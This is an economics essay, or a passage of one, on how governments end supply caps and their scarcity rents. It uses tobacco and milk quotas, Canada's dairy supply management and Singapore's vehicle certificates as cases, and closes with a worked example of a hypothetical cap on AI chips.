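Productivity on Kentucky tobacco farms dropped when farmers learned that a buyout was coming, according to a University of Illinois study described in ScienceBlog's *Tobacco farmers a model for deregulation*. The article compares the farmers to a homeowner who cancels a new kitchen after agreeing to sell the house as it is. Over the ten years of the study, however, productivity rose by 44 per cent overall, while the number of tobacco farms in the state fell from just over 40,000 to just over 8,500.

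The number of US tobacco farms was already falling before the buyout, from about 180,000 in 1982 to 57,000 in 2002, or nearly 6 per cent a year. Kentucky's decline works out at about 14 per cent a year, so the end of the quotas probably made a large difference. Some of the rise in productivity may have come from the least productive farms closing rather than from the others improving.

Prices fell, as economists had expected. Womach had forecast a drop of 20 to 30 per cent, and Capehart a drop of 30 to 40. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra report in *Removal of Government Controls Opens Peanut and Tobacco Sectors to Market Forces* that by 2009 both prices and total acreage were lower than under the quotas. Fewer and larger farms grew tobacco in the regions that suited it best, and demand had started to grow again, particularly from abroad. In 1997 one economist had estimated that American production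 could rise by half without the price supports. The smaller acreage makes that look far too optimistic, although cigarette sales had fallen a good deal since then.

The final law included no separate payment for the communities that depended on small tobacco farms, although earlier bills had included money for their development.

### Why the deal was possible in 2004

Orden compares tobacco with peanuts, whose quotas Congress bought out in 2002, and sugar, whose support programme it left largely intact. Owners of tobacco and peanut quotas were already losing income when Congress acted. Tobacco quota owners had lost the most, and their buyout was more complete, since peanut farmers also received new subsidies. Sugar growers still had generous support and little reason to give it up.

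The shrinking quota gave owners a reason to accept cash while it was available. Otherwise, according to Mathis and Snell, they would watch the asset dwindle and might lose it without compensation. The decline in quota also divided the industry, because growers who leased quota were paying more per pound and selling less tobacco. Orden thinks Congress could not have passed either buyout without substantial support from producers.

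The levy on cigarette companies helped, but may not have been essential. The House had already voted for a taxpayer-funded tobacco buyout, and the peanut buyout had no such levy. But the tobacco payments were more than twice the roughly $4 billion paid for peanuts, and Orden suspects that the cost might have blocked the deal if the 1998 settlement hadn't set a precedent for charging the companies. Few other industries have a customer rich and unpopular enough to be charged for a buyout.

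Both buyouts passed within much larger bills, the first in a general farm bill and the second in the corporate tax bill. The tobacco payments were public, so they don't quite fit Tullock's point that open transfers are too blatant to pass. Still, members of Congress from other states could vote for the tax cuts without defending a separate law that paid tobacco landlords.

The buyout was also easier because a quota was a fixed number of pounds, which Congress could pay for once and abolish. Orden estimates that buying out the main American crop subsidies on comparable terms would have cost nearly $21.5 billion a year for ten years. Those subsidies would also have been difficult to end permanently. In 1996 Congress gave grain and cotton farmers generous fixed payments but left older farm laws in place, and when crop prices fell, it added new payments. The tobacco law, by contrast, repealed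 the quotas and price supports, and Congress has not brought the quotas back.

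## Ending a cap with notice: milk quotas

Congress paid tobacco quota owners more than the market price of their quotas. The European Union ended its milk quotas in 2015 without buying out the holders, but it had announced the date 12 years earlier. In a phase-out like this, holders keep collecting scarcity rent until the cap ends, so the delay works as a kind of compensation.

### What notice does to the price

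Once buyers believe the end date, they will pay only for the rents left before it. With T years to go, a permit that earns R a year is worth

P = R × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r

At a discount rate r of 5 per cent, a permit earning $50,000 a year would sell for $443,000 with 12 years left before the cap ends, $177,000 with four and $48,000 with one. Someone who buys with four years left gets her money back, with 5 per cent interest, by the time the cap ends.

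People who bought before the announcement do lose something, though perhaps not much. If buyers had feared a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year, the permit would have cost $500,000, and setting a firm repeal date 12 years away would cut its value by only $57,000. With one year's notice, the loss would be $452,000. *European dairy policy in the years to come* (van Berkum and Helming, 2006) predicted that farmers who had recently bought milk quota would use the years up to 2015 to write off the cost.

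Consumers pay for the notice period, because prices stay high for longer. The government doesn't have to raise a tax, but it does have to keep its promise to end the cap, and holders can spend the notice period lobbying for an extension. They gain more from an extension as the end date approaches. With one year left, a promise of 12 more years would add $422,000 to the value of a permit that costs $48,000. Someone who bought a permit that late would have a strong incentive to ask for an extension, but she couldn't call a refusal unfair, since she paid for only one year of rent.

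A phase-out therefore deals with the unfairness in Tullock's trap better than with the lobbying. Quota prices can help show whether people believe the cap will end on schedule, because buyers who thought an extension likely would pay more than the formula allows.

### Europe sets a date

In the late 1970s the European Community guaranteed dairy farmers a price well above the world price, and they produced far more milk than people would buy. The Community's stores of butter and skimmed milk powder grew to more than a million tonnes. From April 1984 each producer or dairy had a quota and owed a levy on any milk above it. Under later rules, farmers paid the levy only if their country exceeded its national quota. Agriland's *10 things you need to know about milk quota abolition*, which reprints answers from the European Commission, explains that ministers introduced the quotas for five years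 and then postponed the expiry date several times.

In June 2003 ministers set 31 March 2015 as the end date for milk quotas, but this could easily have been one more extension. *Removing EU milk quotas, soft landing versus hard landing* (Bouamra-Mechemache, Jongeneel and Réquillart, 2008) describes the 2003 decision as prolonging the quotas, and van Berkum and Helming still called the date provisional in 2006. Ministers confirmed the date in November 2008 and agreed to raise quotas by 1 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013, having already raised them by 2 per cent that April. The Commission hoped these increases would gradually shrink the rent and give farmers a "soft landing".

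In some countries, the quotas were already producing little rent. By about 2007 the right to deliver a kilogram of milk every year cost 70 cents in the Netherlands and 15 cents in France, according to Bouamra-Mechemache and colleagues. In the United Kingdom it cost between 2 and 5 cents, because British farmers were producing less than their national quota allowed. Holders of a quota this slack lose almost nothing when it is lifted, so they have little reason to defend it.

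The Dutch price of 70 cents is consistent with buyers believing that quotas would end in 2015. Bouamra-Mechemache and colleagues use estimates for 2000 in which Dutch farmers received 32.2 cents a kilogram and spent 20.6 cents producing an additional one, a rent of 11.6 cents. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, eight years of that rent would be worth 75 cents, while a permanent rent would be worth €2.32. But buyers might also have paid 70 cents if they thought the quotas had about a 12 per cent chance of ending in any given year. Following the price over time would help distinguish these explanations, because it should stay level if the yearly risk is constant and fall every year if buyers expect quotas to end on a fixed date.

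### The last years of trading

German quota prices did fall. Farmers there traded quota through official exchanges from 2000. *15 Jahre Milchbörse* (Dick 2015), a talk by the head of the Bavarian exchange, gives a price of 70 cents a kilogram in April 2001. By November 2003 it was 49 cents, according to the Bavarian state agricultural research centre (LfL 2013). Six years later the German average was 18 cents, according to the farming weekly LW (2009).

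LfL calculates that a farmer who paid 49 cents in 2003 was paying 5 cents for each year of use, including interest. If that yearly cost had stayed the same, the quota's price would have been about 27 cents in 2009, because it had half as long to run. The shorter life explains roughly two-thirds of the fall. A slump in milk prices in 2009 probably explains much of the rest.

By November 2012 German farmers could sell only a third of the quota they offered, and the national trade was worth €3.9 million, the lowest value LfL (2012) had recorded. The price fell to 1 cent the following April, then rose as the end of the quotas approached. The table gives prices in euro cents per kilogram, with Danish prices converted from kroner. The prices come from LfL, LW and *Mejeristatistikken 2014* (2015), the yearbook of the Danish farm organisation Landbrug & Fødevarer.

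| Date | Germany | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | 49 (Bavaria) | |
| November 2009 | 18 (national average) | |
| Early 2013 | 1 (western states) | 3 |
| Summer 2014 | 10 (western states) | 21 |
| November 2014 | 14 (western states) | 14 |

A quota with less than five months to run was worth 14 times as much as one with two years to run. LfL's *Milchquotenpreis steigt noch einmal auf nun 14 Cent* (2014) explains why. Germany had exceeded its national quota by 1.9 per cent in the previous year, and farmers over their own limits had paid a levy of 12.69 cents a kilogram. By November 2014 the country was on course to exceed its quota by more than 4 per cent. Farmers who had already produced the excess milk would buy quota at any price below the levy they expected. Buyers bid 14.6 cents on average, while sellers asked for 4.1 cents.

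High milk prices caused part of the excess. The Dutch trade magazine Melkvee's *April en mei 2015 een tijdelijke dip in melkprijs* (2014) calls the 2013 price historically high and reports that Dutch farmers exceeded their quota by 4 per cent and paid €132 million in levies. Farmers were also building up their herds for a market without quotas, and the extra cows were already producing milk before the quotas ended in 2015. The coming end of the cap made it tighter in its last year. LfL puts the yearly cost of quota at about 5 cents until 2008–09, 2 cents in 2013–14 and 10 cents in the final year. It adds that many farmers took the phrase "soft landing" as a joke.

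In Denmark, the EU charged a levy of about 28 cents for every kilogram above the national quota. On 31 March 2015, the last day of the system, Danish farmers had 13,000 fewer dairy cows than a year earlier because they were trying to avoid the levy, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Kvægbestanden 31. marts 2015* (2015). The next day, the quota no longer limited their production. Van Berkum and Helming had suggested in 2006 that the EU lower the levy during the transition. This would have let efficient farms grow without buying quota and might have prevented some of this waste.

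The late rise came even though buyers, after several postponements, finally believed that the quotas would end on schedule. Dutch farmers could buy quota or lease it for a year, and Melkvee's *Meer handel in melk vooraf* gives both prices just before the final quota year. Buying cost €5.97 for each percentage point of fat in the milk, and leasing cost €5.62. Buyers would still own the quota if ministers changed their minds, but they paid only 6 per cent more for that possibility. A one-in-ten chance of another five years at the same rent would have justified a premium of about 40 per cent.

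### Why farmers accepted it

The Commission's answers in Agriland list several kinds of support for dairy farmers after 2015 but no payment for quota. Farmers had already received some compensation through the 2003 reform, although its stated purpose was to make up for cuts in the guaranteed prices of butter and milk powder. The reform gave farmers in the older member states 3.55 cents a year for each kilogram, and governments based each farm's share on the quota it held. Bouamra-Mechemache and colleagues estimated that by 2014–15 such payments would be worth €3.9 billion a year across the EU, while the price cuts and the soft landing together would cost farmers €6.5 billion a year, a net loss of €2.6 billion.

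That shortfall was spread over a great many farms, and few of them had debts close to a New York taxi driver's. Dick estimates that German farmers spent around €7.5 billion on buying and renting quota over the life of the system. But the average successful buyer in Bavaria spent only €27,661 on the exchange after 2000, and just 18 farms spent more than €250,000. Most had also had years to earn the money back. The burden was heavier for some farmers. Dick's office received 204 court orders from farmers' creditors, and there were many more in northern Germany.

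Many farmers stood to gain from abolition. In van Berkum and Helming's model, the average Dutch farm would be spending €37,000 a year on quota for expansion by 2015 if the system continued. Like the American tobacco growers who leased their quotas, farmers who wanted to expand were paying the scarcity rent to somebody else. In the model, large farms would produce over a quarter more if the quotas ended early. Small farms with high costs would lose 28 per cent of their income, compared with 8 per cent if the quotas stayed and trade talks forced prices down anyway. These small farms had the strongest case for keeping the quotas, but many of them were likely to close either way.

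The quotas had also lost much of their reputation. The EESC's opinion *Expiry of the milk-quota system* concludes that they had not supported prices and incomes well enough. The EESC, which represents employers, unions and other groups in EU lawmaking, asked for more help for small and mountain farms instead of another extension of the quotas.

### Forecasts and results

Van Berkum and Helming cite a 2002 Commission paper, which forecast that if the EU removed both quotas and price supports, output would grow by 12 per cent and the milk price would fall by almost 40 per cent between 2000 and 2015. Forecasts became milder after the 2003 reform cut the supports. Bouamra-Mechemache and colleagues predicted that raising the quotas gradually would increase output by 3.5 per cent and lower the price by 9 per cent, while abolishing them suddenly would increase output by 4.6 per cent and lower the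 price by 12 per cent. Witzke and colleagues predicted that in 2020 output would be 4.4 per cent higher and the price 10 per cent lower without quotas than with them.

The price of milk began to fall before the quotas ended. In November 2014 EU farmers received 34.3 cents a kilogram, 14 per cent less than a year earlier, and deliveries for the year so far were up by 5.1 per cent (eFeedLink's *EU milk deliveries rise 2.5% while prices dip* (2015)). Russia had banned European dairy products that August, and Chinese demand was weakening. Danmarks Statistik estimated that in 2015 Danish deliveries rose by 3 per cent and the price paid to farmers fell by 21 per cent.

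The average EU price reached its lowest point, about 26 cents, in the summer of 2016. This was an obvious moment to bring back quotas, and some farm groups wanted to, but ministers chose temporary payments instead. That autumn the EU offered farmers €150 million to produce less milk for a few months. By late 2017 rising milk prices were encouraging farmers to produce more, the Swiss producers' federation Swissmilk (2017) reported.

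From 2018 to 2020 the EU price averaged around 34 cents, slightly less than 10 per cent below its 2014 level, and by 2020 deliveries were roughly 8 per cent higher than in 2014. The models' predictions of the lasting change in price were therefore close, though world demand makes it hard to say how much of that change was due to abolition. Their predictions of output growth were too low. Farmers also got no warning of the slump from the models. Witzke and colleagues assumed that farms had already finished adjusting, so their model could not show what would happen during the adjustment.

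Farmers' responses varied widely between countries. Witzke and colleagues expected Irish dairy herds to grow by between 11 and 20 per cent, but by 2020 Irish farmers were delivering over 40 per cent more milk than in 2014. Aarhus University's *Milk producers reacted differently at quota expiration* reports that output rose gradually in Denmark and fell in Greece, where farmers couldn't get credit to adapt. In response to low prices, some French and British dairies limited how much milk they would take or paid less for milk above a set amount. Such a limit applies only to the farms that supply one company, which can relax it whenever it wants more milk.

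### New rights in the Netherlands

The Netherlands had a new cap within three years. Dutch dairies had been investing to prepare for 10 to 20 per cent more milk by 2020, according to a parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen. The extra cows would produce manure, which contains phosphate, a nutrient that pollutes water. Van Berkum and Helming had predicted that stricter environmental rules would limit other livestock farming before dairy farming. By the time the quotas ended, Dutch estate agents quoted in Melkvee were listing room to spread manure, land prices and profit margins among the new limits on dairy farms.

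The government had seen the problem coming and in 2014 proposed a law to set conditions on the growth of dairy farms. *Ex ante evaluatie wetsvoorstel Verantwoorde groei melkveehouderij* (de Koeijer, Blokland and colleagues, 2014) assessed the proposal. But in 2015 the Netherlands exceeded its ceiling of about 173 million kilograms of phosphate a year. The EU had made that ceiling a condition for letting Dutch farmers spread more manure than its rules normally allow, so the government had to act quickly.

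In July 2015 the Dutch government announced tradable phosphate rights, which took effect in January 2018. Each right lets a farm produce one kilogram of phosphate a year. Existing farms received rights for free, based on the cattle they owned on the day of the announcement, and the government then cut most farms' rights by 8.3 per cent to bring the total down. During 2018 the rights sold for well over €100 each. A dairy cow requires about 40 rights, so a farmer who wanted one more cow had to spend at least €4,000 on top of the price of the animal.

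This was a new transitional gain, and some of it went to farmers whose milk quotas had just become worthless. The losers included farmers who had trusted the government's promise to end quotas and borrowed to build bigger barns, but hadn't filled them by July 2015. Dutch courts rejected most of their claims, partly on the grounds that farmers should have expected some limit on growth after quotas ended.

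The EU used milk quotas to keep prices up, and it could give up that aim. Phosphate rights protect water, so higher demand for milk is not a reason to end them. The government takes back part of the rights when farmers sell them, which reduces the total without a buyout. It could also have auctioned the rights or given them an expiry date at the start, but farmers already had the cows, so free allocation was probably the easiest way to get them to accept a limit.

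### Payment without much notice in Australia

Australia ended its milk quotas much faster than the EU and compensated its farmers. Until 2000, state governments controlled the price of drinking milk, and several used quotas to decide which farmers could supply it. Drinking milk earned farmers much more than milk for cheese and powder. Victoria produced more than 60 per cent of the country's milk, mostly for manufacturing, and its farmers wanted to sell drinking milk in Sydney and Brisbane. In a December 1999 vote, almost nine in ten of them supported deregulation.

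Once Victoria dropped its controls, the other states could not keep theirs for long, because the Australian constitution protects trade between states and cheaper Victorian milk would have crossed the border. Quota holders in New South Wales were therefore going to lose their rent anyway, and their only choice was whether to be compensated for it. The federal government offered about A$1.7 billion if every state ended its controls, and they all did on or around 1 July 2000.

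Farmers received the money in quarterly instalments over eight years. The government based the payments on how much milk each farm had delivered in 1998–99, with a much higher rate for drinking milk. Consumers funded the payments through a levy of 11 cents a litre, which lasted until 2009. The number of dairy farms fell from almost 13,000 in 2000 to just over 9,000 in 2005. The payments made the change acceptable to farmers who could not have stopped it anyway, much as the buyout did for owners of shrinking tobacco quotas.

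### Why Canada has kept its quotas

Canada still has the system that the EU and Australia gave up. Its version, called supply management, combines quotas on domestic milk with tariffs of over 200 per cent on most dairy products imported beyond a set amount. Without the tariffs, foreign milk would bypass the cap and the quotas would lose most of their value.

Canadian dairy farmers buy quota in units, each of which lets them sell one kilogram of butterfat a day, a little less than a good cow produces. Ontario and Quebec forbid selling a unit for more than C$24,000. Alberta has no such ceiling, and prices there have been about twice as high in recent years. Even at the Ontario price, quota for a herd of 100 cows costs around C$2.4 million. Farmers borrow against their quota, so abolition would also hurt their banks, and each farm has far more money at stake than German farms did in 2015.

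Canada's quotas also keep production well below what farmers would choose at the current price, whereas British farmers in 2007 would not have produced more at the price they were getting. No government has set an end date for the Canadian quotas, so each new buyer pays for rent that could continue indefinitely.

The strongest pressure to change comes from abroad. Canada has opened small parts of its dairy market in three trade agreements and promised farmers about C$3 billion in compensation. These deals left the quotas in place, and farmers learned from the payments what they could demand for further concessions. In June 2025 Parliament passed Bill C-202, which forbids the foreign minister to agree, in any future trade treaty, to let in more dairy, poultry or eggs at low tariffs or to lower the tariffs on imports above the low-tariff limits. Parliament could repeal the law, but it would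 have to do so in public.

The law soon faced a test when the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico came up for review in 2026. On 1 July, the United States declined to extend it (Van Dyk, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*, 2026). An extension would have kept the agreement in force until 2042. Instead, the three countries now face yearly reviews for up to a decade (Global News, *What happens to CUSMA on July 1?*, 2026). The Canadian government told Bergeron that the next steps were very uncertain (*LeBlanc says Canada seeking clarity after U.S. opts for annual CUSMA*, 2026).

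American negotiators called supply management a key irritant. New American tariffs of 50 per cent on a range of Canadian goods were due on 19 August, and early that month the national dairy farmers' organisation urged Ottawa to make no further concessions (Morrison, *Dairy farmers warn against concessions as U.S. tariff deadline looms*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said his government remained firmly committed to protecting dairy farmers (NorfolkToday.ca, *Prime Minister reaffirms support for dairy sector while U.S. pushes for*, 2026).

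Outside pressure worked in Australia because Victorian farmers could send their milk across the state border. American farmers can't do that while Canada's tariffs remain, so the US government has to threaten other Canadian industries. Those threats give Canadian carmakers and metal producers a reason to want the quotas ended, but they also let Canadian dairy farmers present their own interest as a defence of the country against foreign bullying.

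A European-style phase-out might cost Canadian farmers less than they fear. Past quota prices implied that buyers saw a substantial risk each year of losing the rent. If buyers still put that risk above about 6 per cent a year, then at a 5 per cent discount rate, 12 more years of guaranteed rent would be worth more than quota costs today. But farmers would have to trust the government to protect the rent for all 12 years, and it is hard to see how Ottawa could guarantee that with the trade agreement now up for review every summer.

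## Permits that expire

Because Canada's milk quotas have no end date, lifting the cap could cost a farmer decades of income. A government can limit such losses by selling permits that last a fixed number of years.

The permit in the earlier example earns $50,000 a year and sells for $1,000,000 if buyers expect it to last for ever. At the same discount rate of 5 per cent, a ten-year permit sells for $386,000 and is worth $216,000 with five years left. If the government lifts the cap, a holder can lose at most the rent for the years left on the permit. If permits are spread evenly between one and ten years left, the average holder has $228,000 at stake, less than a quarter of what the owner of a permanent permit would lose.

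The state also collects the scarcity rent again each time it sells the permit. If buyers expect the cap to last, selling a ten-year permit every decade for $386,000 is worth as much today as one permanent sale for $1,000,000. If buyers fear a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year, they will pay only $500,000 for a permanent permit and $316,000 for a ten-year one. If the cap survives anyway, the repeated sales are worth $819,000 today, because each buyer discounts only for the risk of repeal within ten years. If the government lifts the cap after ten years, it will have collected $184,000 less than from a permanent sale, but nobody will own a permit that repeal makes worthless.

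A government can keep a cap in place indefinitely by selling a new permit whenever an old one expires. The EU's 2015 date, by contrast, ended the milk quotas themselves. Fixed terms still make a cap easier to lift, because the government can arrange for every permit to expire on the same day. It could sell nine-year permits next year, eight-year permits the year after, and so on until that date.

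### Singapore's certificates

Singapore has capped its number of vehicles since 1990 because it has little land for roads, according to DollarsAndSense's *Guide To Understanding How COE Bidding System Works In Singapore*. Each vehicle needs a Certificate of Entitlement (COE), a permit that lasts ten years. Cars last for years, so the government has to limit the number on the road and not just yearly sales. It has allowed no growth in the number of cars for most of the time since 2018, and new certificates mainly replace those of vehicles that have left the road.

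The Land Transport Authority, or LTA, announces how many certificates are available in each category and auctions them twice a month. Category A covers smaller and less powerful cars, and Category B covers other cars. Bidding stays open for three working days, and bidders can see the current price and raise their offers. All winners in a category pay the same price, just above the highest losing bid. They have six months to register a car and can't transfer the certificate before they do, which makes hoarding difficult. Once the car is registered, the certificate stays with it, so the price of a used car includes the value of the years left on its certificate.

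When the ten years are up, the owner can give up the car or renew the permit without bidding. According to LTA's *Certificate of Entitlement (COE) Renewal*, another ten years costs the average auction price over the previous three months. A five-year renewal costs half as much, but the owner must give up the car when it ends. Owners of private cars can renew for ten years as many times as they like, so someone could keep the same car for 40 years, paying the latest average price every decade.

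An owner who gives up a car early gets back part of the price originally paid for the certificate, in proportion to the time left, as LTA explains. This refund partly insures owners against a looser cap, so they have less reason to fight one, although the treasury has to pay for it. A Category A certificate cost S$92,100 at its peak in January 2013 and less than S$30,000 by the end of 2018, when many old certificates were expiring and supply was plentiful. Someone who had bought at the peak could then scrap or export the car and collect about S$38,000, more than the price of a new ten-year certificate.

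### More certificates, higher prices

Certificates sold in a busy year tend to expire together ten years later, so supply rises and falls in a long cycle. In May 2023 the government began bringing forward certificates it expected to get back in later years of high supply, which it calls "cut and fill". By November 2025 it had redistributed or added more than 30,000 certificates, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Data On "Cut and Fill" Approach to Reassign COE Quotas* (2025). In late 2024 it also planned to add 20,000 certificates over several years, which would raise the cap itself by about 2 per cent.

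At first, the extra supply seemed to work. The Category A price reached S$106,000 in October 2023, according to Motorist's *Car leasing companies not main culprits in rising COE prices*, and dropped to about S$65,000 in January 2024. But buyers then bid it back up, past S$128,000 in October 2025 and to S$139,001 on 4 November 2026 (CNA's *Category A COE premium hits record S$139,001 in latest bidding exercise* (2026)). Two weeks later it had fallen to S$130,100, or about US$100,000 (CNA's *COE premiums close mostly lower in latest bidding exercise* (2026)). Dealers quoted in Wong's *Mainstream cars see biggest drop for 2026 as record premium kills sales* (2026) said the record price had put customers off.

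Demand had grown faster than supply. The Ministry of Transport's *Reasons for Continued Increase in COE Premiums* (2026) cites competitively priced electric cars, and adds that the supply of Category A certificates peaked at the end of 2025. Buyers were also hurrying to buy before the maximum incentive for an electric car falls from S$30,000 to S$20,000 in 2027. A consultant quoted in Wong's *Record Cat A COE* (2026) compares the rush to the "mania" before an earlier cut in 2025.

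Existing owners do not appear to have campaigned against the extra certificates. This is only weak evidence that fixed terms avoid the trap, because rising prices made most owners' cars more valuable. The price drop of early 2024 is better evidence. People who had just paid S$106,000 saw new buyers pay nearly 40 per cent less, and the government still then planned more certificates. When members of Parliament questioned the plan that November, one asked whether it would undermine the aim of a "car-lite" city (Leader of the Opposition's *Impact of Move to Issue Additional COEs on Car-Lite Ambitions* (2024)). But we can't infer from a 2 per cent increase how owners would react if the cap ended.

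Regular sales also let the government change the terms for new buyers without changing existing certificates. In February 2026 it cut a separate rebate on the fee that owners pay when they first register a car. For a car scrapped within five years, the rebate fell from 75 to 30 per cent of the fee. LTA's *Revision of Preferential Additional Registration Fee (PARF) Rebate Schedule and Cap* limits the new rates to cars with certificates from the second auction of that month or later.

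A bigger reform may be harder to confine to new buyers. In October 2026 LTA proposed merging the two car categories and adding a rebate or surcharge of up to S$15,000 depending on the car's value (Wong, *LTA proposes combining car COE categories, adding rebate-surcharge system*, 2026). Dealers expect some mass-market cars to lose resale value (CNA, *Proposed COE changes could reshape Singapore’s used car market, say dealers*, 2026). LTA plans to publish its recommendations by mid-2027.

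### Shanghai's permanent plates

Shanghai also auctions the right to register a car, but its licence plates have no fixed term. An owner who replaces a car can keep the plate for the next one or sell the plate. Plates have cost around 90,000 yuan (about US$12,500) in recent years. If Shanghai lifted its cap, even someone who bought a plate 20 years ago would lose the plate's full value, whereas a certificate bought in Singapore at the same time would already have expired.

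Shanghai's plates don't expire, but they are much cheaper than Singapore's certificates, which limits how much their owners would lose if the cap were lifted. Singapore's owners would have far more to lose if their certificates were permanent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a price of S$130,100 for ten years implies a scarcity rent of about S$16,800 a year. A permanent right to that rent would cost S$337,000. Singapore has roughly 650,000 cars, so their owners would hold rights worth about S$220 billion, more than a quarter of the country's yearly output.

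Shanghai has loosened its cap by giving free plates to many buyers of electric cars, but it has not tried to end the cap, so nobody knows how hard plate owners would resist. Beijing allocates most plates through a lottery and bans their sale, so nobody can legally buy one at a market price. But the scarcity rent then goes to lottery winners instead of the city, and some of them illegally rent out their plates.

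### Long-lived cars and requests for more time

A fixed term can discourage people from buying things that outlast it. Jamus Lim, an opposition member of Parliament, argued for a 16-year certificate because electric cars may last longer than petrol ones (Leader of the Opposition, *Alternative COE Durations for Electric Vehicles*, 2025). A minister replied that the ten-year term was meant to ensure fairness between motorists and had never depended on how long vehicles last.

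Renewal solves part of the problem by letting owners keep a car that is still worth the price of the road space, but they can't know in advance what that price will be. Someone who bought a car in 2020 expecting to renew cheaply in 2030 has since seen certificate prices more than double. A longer term would shift this risk to the government, but it would also give owners more to lose if the cap ended. An auction at least makes the renewal price depend on what other people bid, so officials can't wait until owners have made an expensive investment and then charge them as much as they could bear to pay.

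Singapore's registration-fee rebate probably did more than the ten-year term to send usable cars to the scrapyard. Under the old rates, an owner who had paid S$40,000 in registration fees got S$20,000 back for giving up the car just before it turned ten, and nothing after that. Under the new rates, the S$20,000 falls to S$2,000. The transport minister, Jeffrey Siow, doubts that the cut will change whether many owners renew, according to The Online Citizen's *PARF rebate cuts unlikely to impact COE renewal behaviour, says Jeffrey Siow* (2026). The size of the cut suggests that it will, but the first cars under the new rates won't turn ten until 2036.

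Holders may also ask for extensions, as the EU's dairy farmers did successfully for years. If renewal is free and almost automatic, a permit is effectively permanent. American licences to use radio frequencies are close to this, because they usually last 10 or 15 years but the regulator nearly always renews them for a small fee. Buyers therefore pay a price that reflects far more than one term.

Singapore has been stricter. In 2020 a car owner wrote to a newspaper asking for a brief extension to the five-year renewal. LTA replied in *Extension of five-year period would affect supply of COEs* (2020) that owners knew the condition when they chose the cheaper option, and that extensions would leave fewer certificates for others. At November 2026 prices, a free extra year would be worth about S$13,000 to an owner. The people who would bid for that owner's certificate have an equally direct interest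 in seeing the extension refused, unlike the taxi passengers and milk drinkers in the earlier cases. Refusing is also easier because owners can renew at the market price, so no owner who chose ten years has to give up a car for lack of a certificate.

### The treasury's own interest

When a government auctions permits, it collects the income that private holders would otherwise have received and defended. In the earlier example, with a cap of 40 units, a government that auctioned the permits every year would collect the $800 that went to the holders, and a finance minister asked to end the cap would have to replace that money. New York's medallion auctions gave the city a similar interest in high prices, but the city could raise more money at auction only by selling new medallions.

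Singapore's certificates raise a lot of money. The figures in the table come from the Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of Revenue and Expenditure* (2026) and cover financial years, which begin in April. The 2025 figures are revised estimates, and the 2026 figures are forecasts.

| Financial year | Certificate revenue (S$ billion) | Share of operating revenue | Budget surplus or deficit (S$ billion) |
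|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.3 | 3.4% | −51.6 |
| 2021 | 3.2 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 3.8 | 4.1% | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 4.5 | 4.3% | −2.5 |
| 2024 | 6.4 | 5.5% | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 8.7 | 6.6% | 15.1 |
| 2026 | 9.4 | 7.0% | 8.5 |

Revenue for 2020 is unusually low because the pandemic stopped the auctions for three months. Without certificate revenue, the budget would show a deficit in every year except 2025. The government depends on the money less than this suggests, since it chose to put S$18.9 billion into long-term funds in 2026. It also wasn't relying on record prices in 2025, when it budgeted for S$6.6 billion from certificates and received about S$2 billion more because prices rose unexpectedly. Still, S$9.4 billion a year would be difficult to replace. It is more than the government expects from stamp duty and well over half of what it plans to spend on transport.

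Ending the cap abruptly could also mean paying refunds. If every certificate ran for ten years and nobody gave one up early, about S$22 billion of what owners paid between April 2020 and March 2026 was for years still to come. That is only a tenth of what permanent certificates might be worth.

The revenue may win the cap some support from people who don't drive. Lee reports in *WP's proposal for needs-based COE system benefits too few* that Siow told Parliament the revenue helps keep public transport affordable. So a bus passenger might reasonably prefer expensive certificates to higher fares.

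It is harder to show that revenue has influenced the cap. The government has increased supply since 2023, which seems to be evidence against such influence, but the finance ministry expected the larger quota to raise revenue in 2026. In the example market, loosening the cap from 20 units to 30 also raises auction revenue, from $800 to $900, while removing the cap reduces it to zero. A government that cared only about revenue might therefore loosen the cap somewhat but still oppose removing it.

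The cap's long life doesn't show whether expiring permits make a cap easier to lift either, because Singapore is as short of land as it was in 1990. In the Ministry of Transport's *Response to the Adjournment Motion “Toward Certificate of Entitlement (COE) 2.0”* (2025), Siow called the system "neither perfect nor popular" but noted that even Lim, who wanted to reform it, agreed that the country still needed it.

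Road pricing could provide a better test. Singapore is introducing a satellite-based system that could charge drivers by distance, and members of Parliament have asked when such charges might begin. If the charges controlled congestion well enough, the government would have less reason to limit car ownership. They would also raise money that could replace some of the revenue from certificates.

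## What would hold the scarcity value under a chip cap

Drivers in Singapore pay for the car and the certificate separately, so anyone can see how much of the total comes from the cap. A taxi medallion costs almost nothing to make and never wears out, so buyers pay almost entirely for expected rents or the hope of reselling it. But an AI chip is expensive even without a cap. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, and in a few years faster chips will make it obsolete, eliminating anything that scarcity added to its price.

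The scarcity rent might not go to the chip's owner. If a government limits only production, chips become scarce and their price rises. If factories can make as many chips as they like but owners need a permit for each one they run, chips sell at their ordinary price and the rent is in the price of the permit, as with Singapore's certificates. Company shares may also rise if investors expect higher profits, and lenders who accept scarce chips as security also have a stake in the scarcity.

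### Chips and permits compared

Suppose a cap adds $10,000 a year to what each chip earns, paid at the end of the year. Chips last five years, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The formula for a rent that stops after a fixed number of years gives the scarcity value of a new chip:

$10,000 × [1 − 1.05^−5] / 0.05 = $43,295

In a fleet with equal numbers of chips with one, two, three, four and five years left, the average chip carries $26,821 of scarcity value. If permits carry the rent instead, a permanent permit to run one chip is worth $10,000 / 0.05 = $200,000, and a one-year permit is worth $10,000 / 1.05 = $9,524. The table rounds these figures and shows how they change when the government announces that the cap will end in five years.

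| Asset | Scarcity value if the cap is permanent | Scarcity value after five years' notice |
|---|---|---|
| New chip | $43,000 | $43,000 |
| Average chip in the fleet | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Permanent permit | $200,000 | $43,000 |
| One-year permit | $9,500 | $9,500 |

If the cap ends without notice, holders lose the full amount in the middle column. Five years' notice costs the owners of existing chips nothing, because those chips will all be obsolete before the cap ends. People who buy chips during the notice period pay only for the remaining scarcity, which is about $18,600 on a new chip with two years to go. But even with five years' notice, the owner of a permanent permit loses $157,000 on the day of the announcement. The government would have to give about 47 years' notice to keep that loss to a tenth of the permit's price.

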